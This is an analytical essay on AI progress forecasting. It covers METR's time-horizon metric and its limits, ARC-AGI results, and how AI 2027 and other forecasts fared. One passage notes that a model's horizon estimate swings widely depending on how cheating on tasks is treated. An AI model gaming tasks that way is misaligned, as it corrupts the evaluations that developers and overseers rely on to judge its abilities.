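The best-known trend in AI forecasting is the growth of METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed this metric to express AI capabilities in terms of human ones. METR first measures how long each task takes people, by paying professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task.

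An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

The curve can be very shallow. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures give a k of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, the model would complete about 30% of twenty-hour tasks.

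METR's contractors have never seen the project before, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. If this doubled every task time, it would double all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that grow with task length are worse because they change the slope of the trend. METR has human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample of its peers. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart, which goes too far, since human time does predict fairly well which tasks a model can do. But his objection is strongest for the longest tasks, which most influence the newest models' scores.

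### Three doubling times from one chart

METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes the same space, and fits a straight line. The slope depends on where the line starts. The table lists the doubling times that METR (2026) published in January and adds how long horizons would take, at each rate, to grow from 16 hours to 167, METR's figure for a working month.

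| Models released since | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 22 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 15 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a month-long one (167 hours) takes about 3.4 doublings. If a model had reached 16 hours in April 2026, the month-long horizon would arrive in early 2028, mid-2027 or early 2027, depending on the doubling time. METR's original extrapolation gave a date between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported.

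The longest trend has the most data but mixes very different kinds of models, while the shortest may reflect a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, argues that horizons grew quickly because companies were expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing. Even if growth later slows, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would make horizons about ten times as long.

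The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed.

Even with fixed tasks, each doubling of task length may not add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming equal steps in difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about 4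 minutes, and December 2024, when o1's was about 40 minutes. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 probably look faster as a result.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so whether progress is speeding up can depend on the scale. If horizons are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years, progress is steady when we count doublings and accelerating when we count hours. Using horizons to forecast when AI will complete month-long tasks avoids part of this problem, because the target is a definite kind of task, but the forecaster must still choose a scale on which to draw a straight line.

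### When the tests become too easy

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if its suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, it was running out of such tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than the gap between 16 hours and a working month. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

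With so few hard tasks, small analysis decisions also matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The treatment of cheating can matter far more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranges from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how cheating is treated, a difference of at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

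METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings, so at that pace horizons would reach a month in a little over seven months.

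That forecast would apply only to work with a clear test of success. The new suite also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on these. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

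### Predicting real work from simpler tests

Simple tests can predict some kinds of agent performance. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reduced the scores of about a hundred public models on standard benchmarks to a few underlying abilities, and used these to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. The predictions were accurate, but they were only for scores on other benchmarks.

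Forecasters now use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a similar way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Since the top ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, the rule implies a doubling roughly every four months.

Naam compared horizons calculated this way with data from inside AI companies. He finds that agents doing real work succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The calculated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold error is five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at 131 days per doubling.

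People who know a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, which could explain much of the gap. Most of the rest may come from how tidy the test tasks are. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a 16-point scale of "messiness" that METR applied to its original suite. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

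A constant gap would only delay the forecast, but Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. The company's figures show faster growth at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to its September post, estimates that agents' success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task at a given success rate must have more than doubled in seven months. A rough curve through the four figures gives a doubling every three to four months, about the same as METR's trend.

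This comparison has its own weakness, since researchers may give agents different kinds of work as the agents improve. But Naam could be right about the 80% horizon even if horizons at other success rates are keeping pace. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. Forecasts of when agents will be useful for long tasks that people can check may therefore prove more accurate than forecasts of when people can stop checking.

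General scores also leave out much of what an employer needs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met its standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### If AI changes the pace of research

METR fitted several curves to its data on models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. But AI contributed little to developing most of those models, so the result is weak evidence about what will happen when AI does a large part of the research.

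A feedback loop would be hard to see at first. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. Horizons would then grow from 16 to 167 hours in about 13 months, compared with 15 months if every doubling took 131 days. That difference is much smaller than the one between the trends that start in 2023 and 2024. But in the 3.6 years that the steady trend needs for ten doublings, the accelerating one would in theory double infinitely many times. Similarly, a small change in r can turn a slowdown into an explosion in some growth models.

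A year of data from inside a company may not be enough to tell such cases apart. METR estimates that Anthropic's index, AECI, has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. Both fits include a lasting acceleration, but their projections diverge further each year.

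Outsiders have less evidence. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model's release, often weeks or more later, and it has skipped some important models. If companies held back their best models for longer, public progress could appear to slow while progress inside the companies sped up.

### Which measures would give early warning

Capability scores alone can't show whether AI progress is reinforcing itself, because they also rise when companies buy more computers. Useful measures compare progress with the resources used to achieve it, or track how much work AI has taken over from people.

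| Measure | What a rise could mean | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to growth in research staff and computing | The same effort is producing more progress | Outside estimates; no regular company figures |
| Scores of all models when training ends | Progress is speeding up before the public can see it | Some of Anthropic's AECI scores |
| Success on real research tasks, by length and type | Agents can take over more of the work | OpenAI's figures for several months and Google's for one period |
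| Share of experimental computing directed by AI | AI is making decisions as well as carrying them out | No systematic figures |
| Share of improvements that began as an AI system's idea | AI is supplying the discoveries | No systematic figures |
| Budget up to which AI research is cheaper than human research | Companies gain by moving more money to AI | METR's results for one contest |

METR calls the last of these the expenditure horizon. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 of work on each 1% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly tuned record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training 1% and 1.5% faster, and the six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain and this is only one small task, but the measure includes the cost of experiments as well as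 labour, and it has no top score for better models to saturate. A horizon that grew from thousands of dollars to millions would be a strong sign that AI could take over whole research projects.

Figures on how much people use AI are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The agents may have become more valuable, or researchers may have started giving them more low-value work. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. That is closer to a measure of value, but it is still an opinion about a hypothetical trade.

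Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas produced by AI. OpenAI thinks companies should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. More complete figures would help with a dispute over what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR attributes most of it to AI, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Settling the dispute requires records of staff, computing used for experiments, and algorithmic efficiency over the same months.

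## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many predictions about AI progress are now old enough to check. Some were about which methods would work, and others were about speed.

### Chollet and ARC-AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet introduced a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "colour the largest shape red", and apply it to a new grid. Chollet expected ordinary deep learning to do badly, because it needs many examples of each kind of problem and every puzzle has its own rule. He thought a solver would probably need program synthesis, and later added that a neural network should suggest which programs to try. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted a language model would score 80% within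 a year.

| Date | System | Main method | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first public contest | Search over grid operations that a person wrote | about 20% |
| June 2024 | Ryan Greenblatt's system, with GPT-4o | A language model writes thousands of programs per puzzle | about 50% |
| Late 2024 | Winner of that year's contest | Training at test time | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | Long chains of reasoning | 75.7% to 87.5% |
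| Early 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long chains of reasoning | 98% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Greenblatt's system came closest to Chollet's recipe, because it ran each program on the example pairs and kept the ones that fitted. A system that trains at test time instead makes extra practice pairs for each puzzle by rotating the examples and swapping their colours, briefly trains the model's weights on them, and then answers. This inner loop learns one puzzle without searching over programs.

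Chollet was clearly wrong about the timing, since the o3 preview passed 80% six months after his remark. That run used about 172 times as much computing as the model's lower-scoring run and cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle.

He may have been wrong about the method too. OpenAI staff described o3 as a language model further trained by reinforcement learning. It had no special language for describing grids and no separate search procedure.

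Chollet instead argued in December 2024 that o3 in effect searches for a program, a series of steps in ordinary language that turns one grid into the other, with the trained network guiding the search. GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the puzzles when it answered directly, so a large language model alone was not enough. o3 also did better with more computation per puzzle, as a search would. A reasoning model can guess a rule, try it on the examples and drop it if it fails, much as the generator and verifier do in counterexample-guided synthesis.

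The models' step-by-step reasoning can fairly be described as program search, but if all such reasoning counts, almost any success would have confirmed Chollet's forecast. In 2024 the forecast was useful as advice about what to build, and OpenAI succeeded without building an explicit program searcher. Chollet was right that language models would need to do more than answer directly.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions of ARC-AGI. An entry that trained its model at test time won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, and Google's reasoning system Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at release scored 0.5%. In July, the foundation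 measured Claude Opus 5's score at 30.2%.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods of managing context. Even by the lower figure, AI passed 60% on the third version in under six months, compared with about eleven months on the second and five years on the first.

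### Forecasts of test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

FRI's more recent expert panel expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The best horizon had already reached 3.1 hours in May, and if it doubled every 131 days, it would reach 3.4 hours in less than three more weeks. Naam reads METR's chart as showing 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which would exceed the forecast. The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, was also too low. FRI concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

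Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake about the 50% horizon. On 14 January 2026 she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and, at least some of the time, solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March, Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That may be too high. If The Information's November report is right that GPT-6 Astra can handle about a working week, or 40 hours, the horizon so far is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. However, METR has changed its tasks since then, and the year isn't over.

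Other forecasts were too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 was released that month, and its horizon was about three and a half hours even by METR's later, higher estimate. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code, but Anthropic put its own share at just over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the later deadline.

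### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its writers said it was faster than their median forecasts. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events were only about a month behind the predictions for mid-2025, but those predictions covered only the next few months and were the easiest to verify.

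When the writers graded their scenario, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts points out that this figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Revenue at leading AI companies was 80% of the prediction, and one of the writers replied that revenue has since passed the predicted level.

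In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. Its milestone is an "automated coder", AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change partly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

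In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly earlier and felt somewhat more confident because they had better models and evidence. Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. If METR is right, they should have kept the assumption they weakened in December 2025.

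By this measure, the world is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But Naam finds that the scenario overestimates by a factor of more than 100 how long a task AI can reliably do in real research. Both can be true, because a scenario can get the pace right even if progress happens differently than it describes. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research once it can work alone on very long tasks, while Anthropic told METR that most of its speed-up came from AI assisting people.

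Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was also too low by METR's measure. According to Mowshowitz, he expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's best estimate is about 2 times, though it would not be surprised by 1.3.

Greenblatt's forecast looks more accurate at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on OpenAI's research, reports that the company's version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 1.17 times that, just inside Greenblatt's range. However, the two figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods, and they measure total progress rather than AI's contribution to it.

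### Who changed their minds after METR's report

The clearest changes came from the AI Futures Project. Its forecasts now concern a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. All the group's forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

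According to the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said that he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. His colleague Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats such a short timescale as an outlier even among people who worry about these risks.

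Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he thought the companies' statements had already pointed the same way. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

Anthropic also revised its own assessment. In August it estimated the speed-up at less than 2x. In early November it wrote in a filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that, in the latest filing, Anthropic says it has crossed that threshold.

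Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling impressed people so much. She estimates that AI has made algorithms improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, effective labour has to rise 4 to 9 times, the square of that speedup. Faster progress has also used up the easier ideas sooner, so she guesses researchers now need to be about 10 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain.

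Such self-reports are weak evidence, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. Anyone who doubts the tenfold gain has reason to doubt that AI caused most of the doubling. The philosopher Toby Ord offers another explanation for part of it. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and he thinks such runs bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but outsiders can't check most of the other evidence.

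Lifland and colleagues reached their new dates in several ways. A simple projection of how well AI chooses research directions gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reported productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The resulting dates are fairly close, but the methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it, so one mistake could affect most of them.

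The forecasters are not independent of one another either. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. So several of them changing their minds in the same week is closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks an intelligence explosion "could still go either way". The doubling is evidence against the view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing. It isn't evidence for or against the milder view that a shortage of computing will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

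### Current forecasts

The main published forecasts still differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different milestones.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best people without AI | 2027 |
| Paper by 22 researchers | September 2026 | Automation of months-long research projects | possibly mid-2028 |
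| Thomas Kwa | February 2026 | Automation of 99% of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| FRI's expert panel | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2050 |

The September paper described its date as a tentative extrapolation. Kwa's date comes from a simple model that he described in a note for METR. FRI's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate AI research long before it met that definition. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80% likely.

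On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, the median dates for general AI are later than they were in early 2025. Some of that change may have little to do with AI progress. A separate question about "weakly general" AI, with a median of August 2028, requires one system to pass several specific tests, including a Turing test and an old video game. If nobody runs those tests on one system, the date will move later however capable AI becomes.

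Only the first forecast in the table came after METR's report, so the others may have changed since. OpenAI's researchers provided other new evidence in November, when they said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although one researcher credited an agent with important ideas. A forecaster who thinks choosing good ideas is the main obstacle to automating research therefore has less reason to expect automated research in 2027.

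### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effect on real work. In METR's first trial, for example, experts expected AI to save developers a lot of time, but it slowed them down. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the main exception.

One likely reason is that companies can train AI most effectively on tasks with quick, reliable tests. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research reports that the 50% horizon on such software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, when the expected difference was 4 times. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it estimates that the horizon is a half to a third as long as METR's. Naam's gap is much larger, but he uses an 80% success rate rather than 50%.

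People can easily exaggerate how often forecasters are too cautious, because surprising progress comes with a new product and a headline, but there may be nothing to report when a predicted advance fails to arrive. Suppose ten forecasts prove far too low and ten far too high. If people write about nine of the low ones and three of the high ones, readers will think forecasters usually underestimate AI.

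Deadlines create another bias. A record can only rise, so a forecast of the year's best score can prove too low in February, but nobody can be sure it was too high until December. Anyone who reviews such forecasts partway through the year will therefore find mostly underestimates. Cotra's January forecast and FRI's forecast of the 80% horizon both attracted attention because they proved too low before the year ended.

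The misses are also related. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and ARC-AGI at about the same time, so a forecaster who failed to expect them could miss all three because of one mistake. It is fairer to judge forecasters on a full set of predictions written down in advance. FRI's 2022 tournament and the grading of *AI 2027* both come close to this. The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, while *AI 2027* overestimated progress in the first months it covered.
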